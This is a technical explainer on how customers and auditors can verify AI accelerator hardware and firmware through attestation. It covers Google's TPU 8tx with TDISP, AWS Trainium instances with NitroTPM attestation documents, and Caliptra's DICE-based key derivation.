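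Gibson reports that Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, says customers need to know that their data will stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". If 8tx achieves this, it will offer stronger protection than Private AI Compute, where NCC Group found that Google acting as a whole could still get at the data. AMD says the protection comes from SEV, security features in the TPU, and the host, which checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. According to TechRadar, AMD says prompts, model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, with hardware isolation while the TPU runs.

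### How a chip can earn access to protected memory

A confidential VM normally blocks every device from its private memory, because hardware installed by the operator is untrusted by default. NVIDIA's H100 works around this by exchanging encrypted messages with the VM through shared memory. This protects the data, but each transfer requires extra copying and encryption. Giving the accelerator direct access to private memory would be faster, but the VM would first need to verify the accelerator.

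The industry standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCI Express (PCIe) connection between processors and cards. It builds on SPDM and on a form of link encryption called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE):

1. The processor's security firmware opens an SPDM session with the accelerator. The accelerator sends its certificates, signs a nonce and reports its measurements, and the two sides agree on secret keys.
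2. They use this session to set up encryption keys for the PCIe link. Someone who taps or splices the link can then neither read the traffic nor change it unnoticed.
3. The security firmware tells the accelerator to lock its configuration. If anyone changes a locked setting later, the accelerator enters an error state and loses its access.
4. The virtual machine receives a report of the locked configuration, along with the accelerator's certificates and measurements, and decides whether they are acceptable.
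5. If they are, the virtual machine tells the accelerator to start, and the processor lets it read and write private memory directly.

The signed nonce from step 1 does not prove that the customer's job is running on the chip that signed it. Suppose an operator has two TPUs, one unmodified and one with altered firmware. The operator could attach the altered TPU to the customer's machine and pass the customer's nonce to the unmodified one. The customer would get back a genuine signature from a chip that never ran their job. Steps 2 and 3 prevent this relay, because the chip that signed the nonce also holds the keys to the encrypted link that carries the customer's data.

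Signed evidence from a TPU would still be useful without confidential memory. A host with an Axion processor could pass a nonce to a TPU 8t and return the signed answer, but couldn't forge it. The evidence would show that a genuine chip with certain firmware had answered recently. The customer would have to trust Google that this chip had done the work. That might be enough for an inspector who mainly wanted to count chips, but probably not for one who wanted to know what a particular job ran on.

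AMD's description of 8tx fits TDISP well. 5th Gen EPYC supports SEV Trusted I/O, AMD's own design for connecting devices in this way, and the TPU 8t has a fifth-generation PCIe link, which can carry both IDE and TDISP. But the published accounts of 8tx don't mention SPDM or TDISP, and Google builds both the TPU and the system around it, so Google could just as well use its own protocol.

This matters because of step 4. Under TDISP, the customer's virtual machine receives the accelerator's evidence and decides whether to give the accelerator access. AMD's account describes a check before the accelerator gets access but doesn't specify who sees the result.

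### What Google would have to publish

If a hospital runs a diagnostic model on 8tx and the system follows TDISP, the hospital's virtual machine can read the TPU's certificates and firmware measurements. It can refuse to load any patient data if they look wrong. The hospital can also pass the result to a regulator. AMD's newer confidential VMs, which use SEV-SNP, can ask the processor for a signed report with a 64-byte field for data of the virtual machine's choosing. The virtual machine could fill the field with

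H(nonce || TPU report || K)

where the regulator chose the nonce, H is a hash function with a 64-byte output, and K is the public half of a key pair that the virtual machine has just made. The regulator receives AMD's signed report, the TPU's report and K, recomputes the hash, and checks that it matches. They can then open an encrypted connection with K and know that it ends in the virtual machine that received this TPU report.

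The host might instead do all the checking itself. The hospital would then see only that the TPU worked, much like the implicit attestation between Google's own servers. The hospital could reason that a TPU with access to protected memory must have passed the host's checks. But it wouldn't know what those checks required, and it would have nothing from the TPU to show the regulator.

Even if the virtual machine receives the report, the customer needs to know which certificate authority certifies the TPU's key and needs a trustworthy copy of that authority's root certificate. Google hasn't published a root certificate for this purpose, though it will presumably be the authority, since it designs the chip. In that case, AMD's signature would cover the host and Google's would cover the accelerator, so a customer worried about Google would have independent evidence only for the host.

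Google also has not published the format of the evidence. "Security configuration" could mean a hash of every piece of firmware on the TPU, or little more than a setting that shows the secure mode is on. A hash would let a customer detect that Google had changed the firmware, but the setting would probably stay the same after such a change.

If the evidence contains hashes, the customer needs reference values to compare them with. NVIDIA publishes signed measurements for its GPUs, but Google publishes no equivalent for TPU firmware. Without one, a customer could at best check that all its TPUs reported the same values and that those values stayed the same over time. This would catch a change to one machine, but not firmware that Google had altered on every machine from the start.

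The evidence about the host is also uncertain. AMD uses "SEV" for both its original technology and the whole family. In the original version, the processor measures a virtual machine only at launch and passes the result out through the hypervisor. SEV-SNP lets a running virtual machine request a signed report at any time, and it also protects against memory tampering by the hypervisor. According to Google's documentation, SEV-SNP is available only on N2D machines, which use 3rd Gen EPYC processors. Google Cloud describes its confidential G4 machines, which combine 5th Gen EPYC processors with NVIDIA GPUs, as using SEV. For those machines, the customer relies on the vTPM for evidence about the host, so the signature again chains to Google.

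If 8tx follows the G4 pattern, the customer would therefore get no independent signature even for the host. SEV-SNP looks somewhat more likely for 8tx, because AMD built Trusted I/O on top of it, mainly to allow direct access to protected memory. The processor model doesn't show whether 8tx uses SEV-SNP, since AMD says the cloud provider or server maker has to enable these features, according to EconoTimes.

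It is also unclear how data is protected as it moves between TPUs. According to EconoTimes, AMD says the protection covers data in the host's memory and data moving between the CPU and an accelerator. A large model is split across many TPUs, which exchange intermediate results over their own network without going through the CPU. TDISP protects the connection between a host and its device, so this network would need a separate defence. Google may have one, but a customer would want to know that every TPU in the group had passed the same check, because one altered TPU could corrupt the results of all the others.

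### TPUs in other companies' buildings

For most of the TPU's history, Google could reasonably have treated these details as internal, since it owned every building that contained a TPU. Customers can now put TPUs in their own data centres, according to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), which also says that the TPU business has nearly 100 customers, including frontier AI labs and trading firms. Oracle will offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027, according to Hale's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026). ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026) reports that Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to do so.

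TechRadar reports that select customers will be able to install 8tx itself. In *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026), LeMagIT judges that Google's two newest TPU systems suit private data centres better than the cloud. Lohmeyer argues that the technology lowers the risk that data centre operators will access sensitive data, including in third-party facilities.

In these deals, one company makes the chip and another runs it. An AI lab that rents TPUs from Oracle may want proof that the chips are genuine and run Google's firmware before it sends them the key to its model weights. Like a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, Oracle can't forge that proof without the chipmaker's help. The certificate could therefore be quite strong evidence for an Oracle customer, though it adds little for a Google Cloud customer because Google is checking on itself.

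Google's internal checks are harder to extend to Oracle's machines. Google could connect those machines to its own verifier and send customers the result, but Oracle might not want a competitor's systems to control which of its servers may run. It would be simpler for Google to publish the root certificate and the reference values and let each customer check. Google therefore has a commercial reason to produce evidence for customers, which it lacked when every TPU was in its own buildings. Once it publishes that material for Oracle's customers, it would have little reason to withhold it from its own.

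### When the operator can open the server

The move also gives more people physical access to the machines. A bank might install 8tx in its own data centre and use it to run a model whose weights belong to an AI lab. The bank's staff could open the servers, so the lab would be relying on the hardware to keep the weights from them.

Researchers have published several physical attacks that defeat SEV-SNP's protections. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2024) let an attacker fake attestation, so that a backdoored virtual machine passed as the genuine one. AMD responded with firmware updates for 3rd and 4th Gen EPYC. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) achieved the same result on machines with those updates. It worked on systems with DDR4 memory, including those with 3rd Gen EPYC, the processor in Google's SEV-SNP machines. 5th Gen EPYC uses DDR5, so the attack as published doesn't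 apply to it.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang and colleagues (2025), does apply to DDR5. The researchers obtained signing keys from software inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine, even with Ciphertext Hiding, a defence AMD introduced with 5th Gen EPYC. On Intel machines, they also obtained the keys that sign attestation evidence, which let them forge that evidence. AMD replied that SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist physical attacks and that it didn't plan a fix. It said much the same about *Battering RAM*.

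The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one, but it would still undermine the hospital's arrangement. The regulator trusts the connection because only the virtual machine has the private half of K. An attacker who extracted it could impersonate the virtual machine, and AMD's signed report would still be genuine. The same attack at the bank would let the attacker impersonate the attested machine and ask the lab for its weights.

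AMD's position is reasonable for a locked building run by a company with no motive to attack its own customers. But if 8tx relies on SEV-SNP, that position is much harder to reconcile with selling 8tx as protection against the people who run the building. Seals, cameras and inspections could provide some of the missing protection, but the customer would then have to trust whoever checks them.

### What Apple asked of Google

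Apple faced a similar problem when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, to Google Cloud in June 2026. Apple has unusual bargaining power, and its terms suggest what a careful customer would want from 8tx. However, Apple's deployment uses NVIDIA GPUs, so it provides no evidence about TPUs.

An 8tx host could meet Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust if a customer received evidence from both AMD's processor and Google's Titan. Only Google would vouch for the TPU, but a second company could watch Google put the keys into the chips and sign its own list of those keys. This would make it harder for Google to vouch for a TPU that didn't exist, although it wouldn't show what was in the silicon.

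Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its service also gives some protection against stolen keys. An attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server can use it to sign convincing evidence, but Apple has no reason to accept a machine that isn't in the ledger. A key from a listed machine would still work until Apple noticed the theft and revoked the key. Google could give 8tx customers a similar ledger, with an entry for each TPU and its public key. For TPUs at Oracle or in a bank's data centre, it would help if someone other than the building's operator kept the ledger.

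## What can an AWS customer verify about a Trainium instance?

AWS rents out Trainium chips attached to virtual machines, called instances, in its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Since September 2025, customers have been able to request a signed document describing the software an instance booted, which anyone can check using a root certificate that AWS publishes. On a Trainium2 instance, the document can cover every program the customer installed. It does not cover the firmware on the Trainium chips, and it depends on a server that only AWS checks.

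### What AWS checks before a customer arrives

An EC2 server contains several computers. Customers' programs run on the main board's processors. The other computers are Nitro Cards, which handle networking, storage and management commands, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The cards also hold the keys that encrypt network traffic and stored data. AWS says that neither its staff nor any code on the main processors can read those keys.

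The Nitro Controller card is the root of trust for the whole server. It starts from code in read-only memory and checks each later stage of its own firmware. A TPM releases the keys to the next stage only if the measurements are unchanged. Otherwise, the boot stops and AWS takes the server out of service.

The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset until the Nitro Controller has verified the main board's firmware. The chip also intercepts later attempts to write to the firmware's storage. This matters most when a customer rents a whole server without a hypervisor, because the customer could otherwise leave altered firmware for the next customer.

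On a server that will host virtual machines, the Controller then loads the Nitro Hypervisor, a small signed program with no network connection and no way to log in. The hypervisor divides the processors and memory among instances and assigns accelerators to them. AWS can replace the hypervisor while customers' instances keep running. This lets AWS fix bugs quickly, but an instance may later be running on a different hypervisor from the one it started on.

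AWS doesn't share the results of any of these checks. Customers can't query the TPM that protects the Controller, and AWS gives them no measurements of the Controller's firmware, the main board's firmware or the hypervisor.

The same checks may cover Trainium. The Controller manages the firmware on the server's other components, and Annapurna Labs, the Amazon team that designs the Nitro hardware, also designs Trainium. AWS probably checks what its own accelerators are running. But its account of the boot process doesn't mention accelerator firmware, so it is a guess that this evidence exists even inside AWS.

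### From an image to a key

AWS (2025) made EC2 instance attestation generally available on 23 September 2025 and said the feature covered "instances with AI chips and GPUs". Before then, customers could build an instance that nobody could log in to, but they could not prove that a particular instance was built that way.

Suppose an AI lab wants a bank to run the lab's model in the bank's own AWS account, without letting the bank's staff copy the weights. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the process:

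1. The lab writes a recipe for an Attestable AMI. An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is the disk image that an instance starts from. The recipe lists the software to include and leaves out anything that would let a person log in.
2. A build tool turns the recipe into an image and outputs its reference measurements, which the lab records.
3. The bank launches an instance from the image with NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM, enabled. The NitroTPM's registers record what boots.
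4. A program in the instance makes a key pair and requests an attestation document. The document contains the register values and the program's public key, and the hypervisor signs it.
5. The program sends the document to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), along with a request to decrypt the key to the model's weights. KMS checks the signature and compares the registers with the reference measurements in the lab's policy.
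6. If they match, KMS decrypts the key to the weights and encrypts it again with the public key from the document. Only the program that holds the private half can read the answer.

Two AWS staff demonstrated a similar arrangement in December 2025 with a 4-gigabyte copy of the Mistral 7B model, according to Kazuya's transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. They also hashed the weights into PCR15, one of the registers left free for customers. The bank in the example could use that register to confirm that it was using the model it had paid for.

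The instance can include a nonce in its document, but AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* notes that KMS doesn't use it. Someone could therefore send KMS an old document, but they would gain little because KMS would encrypt its response with the original program's public key.

In this example, KMS is the verifier, so the lab relies on AWS's verdict. The lab could instead check the attestation document itself, because AWS documents the format and publishes the root certificate so that others can build their own verifiers. This makes the document customer evidence, which an auditor can check on a laptop without contacting AWS.

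### How one register covers a whole disk

The boot measurement of an Attestable AMI covers far more than an ordinary one, which might cover the kernel and little else. An Attestable AMI packs the kernel, the first startup programs and the kernel's command line into a single boot binary. The command line contains a hash of the main file system, which holds everything else on the disk. The instance's firmware hashes the boot binary into PCR4, so the value of that register depends on every file in the image.

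The toy hash from earlier, the remainder after dividing by 89, shows how this works. Suppose the file system is the number 6020, so its hash is 57. The boot binary combines a kernel, 31, with that hash to make 3157, and its own hash is 42. Extending an empty PCR4 with 42 gives 42. If someone adds a remote-login program and the file system becomes 6029, its hash becomes 66, the boot binary becomes 3166, and PCR4 holds 51. If an attacker changes the file system but keeps the old boot binary, the kernel rejects the file system because its hash isn't 57.

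A verifier also checks PCR12, which records the command line passed to the boot binary, because PCR4 alone doesn't show whether someone started the approved binary with a different command line.

A customer who updates images often may prefer PCR7, which records the rules for which signed boot software may run. Its value stays the same across images signed with the same certificate. But AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* points out that old images signed with that certificate will also keep passing. A policy based on PCR7 will therefore accept an old image with a security hole, even after a newer version fixes it, until the customer changes the certificate.

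AWS leaves the image's contents to the customer, so an auditor still has to read the recipe and build the image, or trust someone who has. Nix, one of the two build tools in AWS's demonstration, supports reproducible builds, so the auditor can get the same image and measurements from the same recipe.

### Checking a document by hand

The document uses CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a compact binary format. A COSE_Sign1 structure, the standard CBOR wrapper for a message with one signature, holds four items: a header that names the signature algorithm, an empty second header, the document and the signature. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists what the document contains:

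- an identifier for the hypervisor module that issued it, and the time in milliseconds
- the PCR values and the name of the hash function, SHA-384, which makes each value 48 bytes long
- the certificate for the signing key, and the chain of certificates above it
- up to three optional fields of at most 1,024 bytes each, for a public key, a nonce and any other data the instance wants signed

Suppose an auditor has built the toy image above and expects PCR4 to hold 42. They send the instance the nonce 6183 and get a document back.

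1. The auditor decodes the outer structure and takes out the document.
2. The chain lists the root certificate first, followed by intermediates A and B. The auditor puts the signing certificate at the front and reverses the rest, to get signing certificate, B, A, root. They check that each certificate's key was signed by the next one's and that none has expired.
3. They compare the root's fingerprint with the one AWS publishes, which begins 64:1A:03:21.
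4. They use the key in the signing certificate to check the signature on the document.
5. The nonce field holds 6183, so the document is fresh.
6. PCR4 holds 51, so the auditor rejects the instance.

The first five steps succeed because the document is genuine. It accurately reports that the instance booted the wrong image.

If the document had passed, the auditor would encrypt their messages with the public key in it, so that only the attested instance could read them.

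AWS also tells verifiers to turn off certificate revocation checks. An auditor who does this won't learn from a revocation list that someone has stolen a signing key. The auditor has to rely on the certificates' expiry dates instead, and the root certificate is valid for 30 years.

### Two registers that never change

PCR0 and PCR1 normally record the first firmware a machine runs, but in a NitroTPM document they hold constant values. AWS controls this early firmware and says the constants let it update the code safely. Without them, an AWS firmware patch would change PCR0, and a customer who had tied a key to that register could lose access to their own data at the next boot.

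But the constants don't reflect the firmware code that the other measurements depend on. The early firmware loads the boot binary and hashes it into PCR4. Modified firmware could load a different binary and record the hash of the approved one, and PCR0 would not change. AWS could do this, and so could an intruder who got altered firmware past AWS's own checks. A lab trying to deceive an auditor couldn't, because it doesn't control the firmware.

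AWS could probably have avoided the lockout without hiding the firmware. A KMS policy lists the registers it depends on, so a customer could leave out PCR0. Some disk-encryption software uses PCR0 by default, which is a reason to keep the constant there. AWS could still report the real firmware hash and the hypervisor hash in new fields of the attestation document, and customers who didn't need them could ignore them.

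The signature does provide some indirect evidence about the host. According to Alex Graf, one of the AWS engineers in Kazuya's transcript, only Nitro environments can access the signing key. If so, a valid signature implies that the server belongs to AWS's fleet and presumably passed AWS's boot checks. Google's servers implicitly attest to each other in much the same way.

### Which Trainium machines support it?

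As of July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists two families of Trainium instances, Trn2 and Trn2u, which both use Trainium2. It omits Trn1 and Trn1n, which use the original Trainium chip, and Trn3, which uses Trainium3.

| Instance family | Chip | On the NitroTPM list? |
|---|---|---|
| Trn1, Trn1n | Trainium | No |
| Trn2, Trn2u | Trainium2 | Yes |
| Trn3 | Trainium3 | No |

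The omission of Trn3 is odd. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) says that these machines became generally available on 2 December 2025, more than seven months before the date of the list. However, AWS's general catalogue of *accelerated computing instances* also omits Trn3, so the documentation may be out of date. A customer who rents Trn3 should ask AWS whether it supports NitroTPM, or try to launch an instance with NitroTPM enabled. They should do this before starting any work, because customers can enable NitroTPM only at launch, according to AWS's *Enable or stop using NitroTPM on an Amazon EC2 instance*.

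For now, the support for Trainium2 matters more than the gap. Anthropic uses so many Trainium2 chips that much of the Trainium capacity behind frontier models is probably on instance types that can produce these documents. Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have said whether any lab has turned the feature on for a training run.

### The chip itself

In another talk from the same conference, AWS product manager William Yap said that NitroTPM measures "everything about that EC2 instance". He also said that the AI chip sits within the instance's protected boundary, according to Kazuya's other transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Being inside that boundary means that the hypervisor has assigned the chip to this customer and keeps others away from it, not that NitroTPM measures the chip. AWS's list of registers includes the boot software, its settings and some space for the customer's own hashes,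 but has no entry for an accelerator's firmware.

AWS describes PCR2 as covering "extended or pluggable executable code", but doesn't say that Trainium contributes anything to it. By convention, this register records code that a plug-in card supplies for the host's processor to run during boot, not the firmware that runs on the card.

The document doesn't show whether a Trainium chip is present, because none of its standard fields gives the instance type or the number of accelerators. In AWS's demonstration, the presenters explained that a customer can build one image to run on several instance types. The same PCR4 value could therefore come from a machine with 16 Trainium2 chips or, if the image supports it, from one with none.

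Software in the image can fill part of this gap. A program could count the Trainium chips, run a calculation with a known answer on each, and put the results in the document's field for extra data. An auditor who had read the program could trust it to report the results accurately. This would be fairly good evidence even if the lab were dishonest, because AWS attaches the hardware and the lab can't easily fake a chip. It would be poor evidence about the firmware, because altered firmware could do the test calculation correctly and change something else later.

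A certificate for each chip, or a firmware measurement signed by the chip, would solve the problem directly. Web searches in December 2026 for Trainium together with attestation, firmware, secure boot and root of trust found neither. They also found no SPDM report from a Trainium chip, though none used SPDM as a search term. The searches didn't cover patents, academic preprints or the source code of Neuron, AWS's driver for the chip, which might show whether the driver loads firmware itself. AWS may have built an identity into the chip and kept it internal, but a customer still couldn't check it, and the document fails the condition that evidence must cover the accelerator.

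AWS's latest announcements don't seem to change this. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that AWS launched its seventh generation of Nitro Cards on 1 December 2026 and expects machines with Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. The new cards' advertised improvements are in networking, and Haranas mentions no attestation for either product. By contrast, Google has announced TPU 8tx, whose host checks each accelerator, though customers can't use it yet.

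### The links between chips

A large training job also depends on the connections between chips. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture*, a Trn2 instance joins 16 Trainium2 chips with NeuronLink, AWS's chip-to-chip connection. An UltraServer joins 64 chips across four instances. Larger jobs also send data between machines over AWS's network through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA).

In April, AWS (2024) set a standard for these connections: "All externally accessible links between the devices must be encrypted." It already encrypted traffic through EFA, and said the upcoming Trainium2 would offer secure communication between devices. It also planned to let customers send encrypted data all the way to the accelerator. The data would be decrypted only after the application had passed its checks.

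AWS delivered part of this plan with EC2 instance attestation, which lets KMS withhold a key until a Trn2 instance proves what it booted. Searches found no later statement that AWS had delivered the planned encryption on NeuronLink or on the PCIe link between the host and the chip, though it may well have done so. Even if it has, a customer cannot use the attestation document to check that encryption is on, or that the chip at the other end of a link is genuine.

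For an UltraServer, the customer would collect four attestation documents, one from each instance. The customer could use them to verify that all four instances booted the same image, but not that the 64 chips were connected to each other as AWS described.

### Why an enclave doesn't help

AWS has offered attestation since 2020 through Nitro Enclaves, and older discussions of AWS attestation usually refer to these. An enclave is a separate virtual machine that a customer creates from part of an instance's processors and memory. It has no network connection, permanent storage or login, and can communicate only with its parent instance, over a local channel.

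AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives the same root certificate and nearly the same fields for enclave documents as for NitroTPM documents, but the registers mean different things. In an enclave's document, PCR0 is a hash of the whole enclave image and is usually the most important value to check, while in a NitroTPM document it's one of the two constants. An enclave verifier that compares PCR0 with a fixed value could therefore accept any NitroTPM instance if someone adapted it by changing only the field names and the expected value.

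Enclaves also can't use accelerators. Graf said that they get processors, memory and the local channel but no GPUs, and recommended EC2 instance attestation to customers who need a GPU. Yap said that adding networking, storage and accelerators to an enclave would have turned it into something like an ordinary instance, so AWS decided to bring the enclave's attestation to ordinary instances instead. An enclave could still protect a small secret during a training run, such as a key for signing logs, but the training itself would have to happen outside it.

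### When AWS vouches for AWS

The biggest objection to this evidence is that all of it depends on one company. Amazon designs the Trainium chip and the Nitro Cards, writes the firmware and the hypervisor, and controls the root key that endorses the signatures. AWS would not need another company's signature to issue a false document.

AWS says in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) that there is no mechanism for anyone, including its own staff, to log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory. The available administrative commands require authentication and are logged. AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms, so violating it would be a breach of contract.

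It also points to an outside review of the Nitro design, which NCC Group carried out for AWS and published in May 2023. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the report as finding "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's security claims. Most of the seven claims concern what an AWS employee or an administrative command can reach. The last is that hosts run only tested and signed software that arrives through an authorised deployment service.

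This design is a convincing defense against a rogue employee because it removes the most common way for an insider to do harm. An engineer who wanted to steal a model's weights could not log in, run a command that returns memory or install a program directly.

It's much less reassuring about AWS as a company. The seventh claim is that no employee acting alone can put code on a host. That doesn't rule out AWS signing a new hypervisor and sending it out through the authorised service, which is how AWS delivers every update. A hypervisor that copied memory or signed false PCR values would arrive in the same way. Customers' instances would keep running, and their attestation documents would look normal. NCC Group found a similar weakness in Google's Private AI Compute.

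The review also predates most of what a Trainium customer would rely on. AWS commissioned it in the last quarter of 2022 as an architecture review of specific claims about the system's administrative interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Trainium2 was still "upcoming" in April 2024, and the NitroTPM attestation document dates from 2025. None of the seven claims reviewed is about the key that signs NitroTPM attestation documents or the firmware on an accelerator.

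In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the system's code that keeps virtual machines apart, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. According to Wilson, the proof shows that the code is free of memory errors and lets no unauthorised information flow between virtual machines. This is stronger evidence than any review by consultants, who can only say that they found nothing wrong. But customers have no measurement showing that their server runs the proven code. A hash of the isolation engine in the attestation document would provide one, though customers would still have to trust AWS to report it honestly.

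How much this matters depends on whom the auditor suspects. If the auditor suspects a lab of misdescribing the software it runs on rented Trn2 instances, the documents would be good evidence of what the lab booted, because AWS is a third party and the lab can't forge AWS's signature. AWS does have an incentive to favor a lab like Anthropic, which is an enormous customer, but faking evidence for one customer would put its business with all the others at risk.

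Amazon also builds its own models. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the newest, Ergo, runs on Trainium3. If Amazon made a claim about how it trained such a model on its own chips, it would also sign the evidence for that claim.

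## How does a chip with Caliptra produce its evidence?

Google and AWS do not document any way for a customer to get a signature from a TPU or Trainium chip itself. Chip designers can provide such signatures by building in Caliptra, an open-source block with its own processor, firmware, read-only memory (ROM) and cryptographic circuits. The rest of the chip sends commands to Caliptra through a shared buffer called the mailbox.

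AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, maintains the design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says that anyone may build the block into a chip. The founders want chipmakers to use the published code unmodified, which would let a verifier who understands one vendor's evidence understand another's. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, and it boots and makes its keys in under 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), so it adds little to a chip's size or startup time.

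### A new secret for each piece of firmware

Caliptra's keys follow a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. A TPM signs with a key that stays the same whatever the machine boots, and its registers record the firmware. In DICE, the firmware helps to determine the key:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next firmware)

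KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that turns a secret and other data into a new secret. Each program receives its own secret but can't use it to compute the previous program's secret. Each secret also yields a key pair. The previous program's key signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of the new firmware.

In a toy version, the KDF puts the secret and the hash side by side and takes the remainder after dividing by 89, like the toy hash used earlier. Suppose the current secret is 37 and the next two programs are the numbers 5214 and 7306. Someone then changes one digit of the first program to make it 5814.

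| | Original | One digit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting secret | 37 | 37 |
| Hash of the first program | 52 | 29 |
| First program's secret | 14 | 80 |
| Hash of the second program | 08 | 08 |
| Second program's secret | 73 | 87 |

The second program is the same in both columns, but its secret still changes because it depends on the first program's secret. The first certificate contains a different hash and public key. The second contains the same hash, but a different public key and a signature from a different key. Changing one byte of real firmware also changes every later key and certificate.

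Caliptra also checks the signatures on its own firmware, so it would normally refuse to run code that a thief had altered. DICE is more useful against firmware that has a valid signature but isn't what the verifier expects, such as an old version with a known security hole or a special version that the vendor signed for one customer. Such firmware could boot, but it would get different keys, and its hash would appear in its certificate.

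### From the fuses to the runtime key

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* main specification sets out the boot process, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification gives the exact derivations:

1. **The fused secret.** The chip's fuses hold a 512-bit number, unique to the chip, in scrambled form. At power-on, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles it into the Unique Device Secret (UDS). The hardware puts the UDS in a key vault, where firmware can use a secret but can't read it.
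2. **The initial device identity (IDevID).** The ROM derives a new secret from the UDS, erases the UDS, and derives the IDevID key pair. No firmware goes into this derivation, so the chip gets the same IDevID at every normal boot.
3. **The local device identity (LDevID).** The ROM mixes in "field entropy", random data that the chip's owner can burn into the fuses, and derives the LDevID key pair. It signs the LDevID certificate with the IDevID key and then erases the IDevID private key.
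4. **The firmware check.** Caliptra's firmware has two parts, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The ROM checks that both the vendor and the owner have signed them. It also rejects firmware older than a minimum version recorded in the fuses, unless the vendor or owner has turned that protection off.
5. **The FMC key.** The ROM extends a register, PCR0, with the chip's security settings, hashes of the keys that signed the firmware, and the hash of the FMC. It combines PCR0 with the LDevID secret to derive the FMC's secret and key pair. The LDevID key signs the FMC's certificate, and the ROM erases the LDevID private key.
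6. **The runtime key.** The FMC hashes the runtime firmware, derives a secret and key pair for it, and signs its certificate.

An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware can't make the chip issue itself a new LDevID certificate, because the IDevID private key is gone until the next cold boot.

In step 5, the ROM uses a register instead of the firmware hash alone so that the chip's settings also affect the keys. One of those settings records whether the debug port is open. When someone unlocks debugging, Caliptra also clears its key vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known value. An engineer can then inspect the chip, but the chip can no longer sign with its normal keys.

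### Who signs the first certificate

Caliptra can sign every certificate except the first, the IDevID certificate, which the vendor's certificate authority has to sign. At the factory, Caliptra makes the IDevID key pair and outputs a certificate signing request. The certificate authority then signs the certificate using a secure signing machine connected to the production line. The certificate expires in the year 9999, and the vendor can't renew it.

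According to the specification, someone on the production line could replace a Caliptra 1.0 chip's certificate request with their own and get a genuine certificate for a key outside any chip. Version 2.0 added integrity protection for the request.

The vendor could also keep a copy of the secret. In subsystem mode, one of Caliptra's two operating modes, the chip can generate the number stored in its fuses, the vendor can supply it, or both can contribute to it. A vendor that supplied the number and also knew the key Caliptra uses to unscramble it could compute the chip's IDevID key without the chip. The unscrambling key may be the same for a whole class of chips, though the specification recommends a different one for each chip.

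Even if the chip makes its own secret, the vendor can sign a certificate for a key that was never in a chip. Open circuitry therefore doesn't help a customer who wants to check on a company that both makes and runs its chips.

The chip's owner can add protection against supply-chain attacks. Suppose a thief extracts the UDS from a chip on its way to a data centre. The thief can then compute the chip's IDevID key and impersonate the chip. When the chip arrives, the owner burns field entropy into its fuses and restarts it, which gives it a new LDevID. The owner registers this LDevID and rejects any other for that chip. The thief doesn't know the field entropy, so the UDS is no longer enough to impersonate the chip.

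This works only if the owner is dealing with the real chip when registering the LDevID, because the thief could otherwise register a false one. The owner also has few chances to do it, because Caliptra has only two 16-byte slots for field entropy and each can be used only once. A second-hand buyer may find both full.

The owner can also issue its own certificate for the IDevID, LDevID or FMC key. A verifier who trusts the owner can then start from that certificate instead of the vendor's. The FMC certificate identifies the owner's firmware-signing key, so a verifier can check who approved Caliptra's firmware.

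The cloud company owns the accelerators it rents out, though, so these features do much more for a cloud company that doubts its suppliers than for a tenant who doubts the cloud company. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), a newer specification called Device Identity Provisioning would let tenants install their own certificates.

### Getting the evidence out

The certificates up to this point describe Caliptra's own firmware. An accelerator also runs firmware elsewhere on the chip, and a customer probably cares more about that firmware.

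CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes how those measurements reach Caliptra. Before the surrounding chip runs a piece of firmware, its boot code hashes the firmware and sends Caliptra the 48-byte hash with a 4-byte label. Caliptra extends PCR31 with the hash and stores it for later certificates. Caliptra's ROM can accept only eight measurements before the runtime firmware starts. If the chip needs more before then, attestation must stay off until the next cold reset.

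Caliptra has 32 registers. PCR0 to PCR3 cover its own firmware, PCR31 takes the measurements just described, and the surrounding chip can freely extend the other 27.

The simplest form of evidence is a PCR quote. A program sends Caliptra a 32-byte nonce. Caliptra hashes the nonce with all 32 registers, signs the result with the FMC key, and returns the register values and the signature. The verifier checks the quote much as they would check a TPM's.

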